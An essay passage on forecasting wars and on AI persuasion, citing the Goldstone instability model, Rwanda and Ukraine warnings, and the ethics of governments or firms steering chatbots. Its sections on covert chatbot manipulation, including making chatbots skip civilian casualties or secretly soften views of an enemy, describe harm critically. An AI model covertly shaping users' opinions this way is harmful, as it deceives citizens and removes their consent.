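Forecasters try to identify countries at risk before violence starts. Jack Goldstone and colleagues described one of the best-known systems in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), which grew out of a CIA-funded research project. The model estimates a country's risk of civil war or democratic collapse from its type of government, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and official discrimination against minorities. In tests on events between 1955 and 2003, it distinguished, two years ahead, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with more than 80% accuracy.

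That accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because such crises are rare. Suppose four out of 160 countries will have one, and the model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will and 80% of those that won't. It would flag about three of the four, but also about 31 of the 156 countries that stay stable. A foreign minister would receive about 34 warnings, of which about three would be right.

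Newer systems also use news reports. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used software to sort more than four million newspaper articles by subject, then looked for the mixtures of subjects that tended to come before violence. Recent fighting is one of the best predictors of more fighting, so it is harder to predict the first outbreak in a peaceful country, where prevention would be cheapest. Language models can process far more reports in more languages, and may improve these forecasts. But both systems deal mainly with conflict inside countries. Wars between states are so rare that any model has few examples to learn from.

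Even a specific warning may change nothing. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, told headquarters in New York that an informant had been ordered to register the Tutsis in the capital and suspected the aim was to exterminate them. Dallaire wanted to seize the militia's hidden weapons. His superiors refused, fearing a repeat of Somalia, where 18 American soldiers had died in a single battle three months earlier. Acting would have put the UN at immediate risk to prevent a genocide that was still only a possibility.

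Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American government warned publicly and in detail that an attack was coming. The warning helped Ukraine's allies respond quickly but did not prevent the invasion. Putin was the person who could have called it off, and a forecast gave him no new information about his own plans.

### The same tools in the hands of a war party

A government that wants a war could use all of these tools too. Translation carries propaganda across borders, and a system that finds statements most people will support could also find the most popular case for an invasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. They also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations.

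Control of AI could concentrate power over opinion in two ways. If only governments and large companies have the best systems, they can argue more effectively than their critics. If everyone has access, the firms that build the systems still decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose most citizens ask one company's chatbot whether a war is justified. The company could influence the answer without publishing a false statement by having the chatbot decline to discuss civilian casualties.

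Governments can impose such choices on firms. In March 2022 Russia introduced prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading what it considers false information about its armed forces. A chatbot provider that obeyed this law could not give Russians an honest account of the war. Since 2023 China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

Persuasion still has limits. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people have little attention to spare, and that few would spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot unless paid. In Rwanda, the station's influence depended on militias, officials and the threat of punishment. AI propaganda is likely to be most dangerous where a government already controls the police and the news, because people who doubt the message will have nowhere to check it and good reason to keep quiet.

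### Peace by managed opinion

Suppose instead that the people who control the AI want peace. They could secretly adjust the chatbots in two hostile countries so that every conversation made the other side seem a little more human. If this worked, it might save many lives, and anyone who objected would have to explain why it was better to let people go on hating each other than to manipulate them.

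UNESCO's founders would still have objected. They wanted support for peace to be "sincere", and the same preamble commits governments to the "unrestricted pursuit of objective truth". People have not agreed to peace if someone else has secretly changed their opinions. Their good will also depends on whoever controls the system, and the next government could use that system to make them hate again.

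Yugoslavia shows how this can happen. Under Tito, the state promoted "brotherhood and unity" and punished people who stirred up ethnic hatred. Its peoples lived together without war for more than 40 years. Tito died in 1980, and by the end of the decade Slobodan Milošević had taken control of Serbia's state broadcaster, which had carried Tito's message of unity, and used it to spread fear of the other peoples. War began in 1991. Economic collapse and the end of the Cold War also contributed.

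Defenders of peaceful persuasion can reply that all societies shape minds. Governments make children go to school and decide what they learn about past wars. Public broadcasters choose which voices to put on air. France and Germany have sent millions of young people on exchanges since 1963, partly to end a hostility that had led to three wars in 70 years. In 2006 they published a joint history textbook. Few people would call the resulting friendship false, so influence alone cannot make a managed peace objectionable.

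One difference between a textbook and a chatbot is that any parent, journalist or foreign historian can read the textbook and complain about it, while the chatbot may say something different to each user in private. To make a chatbot comparably open, its owner would have to publish its instructions and let outsiders test how it discusses a war or an enemy.

People also need rival sources. A French pupil can find a German account of 1914, or a French one that blames France. Ten chatbots would offer little protection if one company or ministry controlled all their answers about the enemy, but two or three independent ones and a free press would make lies much harder to hide.

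Consent is easier to see in the experiments. Tessler and colleagues told their participants that a machine had written the statements, and the participants could criticise or reject them. Hackenburg and colleagues had a scientific reason for not telling people whether they were talking to a machine, but a government that did the same would be deceiving its citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that messages labelled as AI-generated persuade just as well, but a label would let people refuse the conversation, or at least ask who was paying for it.

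A government that is preparing for war has good reason to refuse all three conditions. If it refused them, its citizens would hear only its own case, while a more open rival's citizens would hear both governments' cases. The two governments could promise not to use AI covertly on each other's people, but a conversation on a private phone would be even harder to inspect than a data centre.
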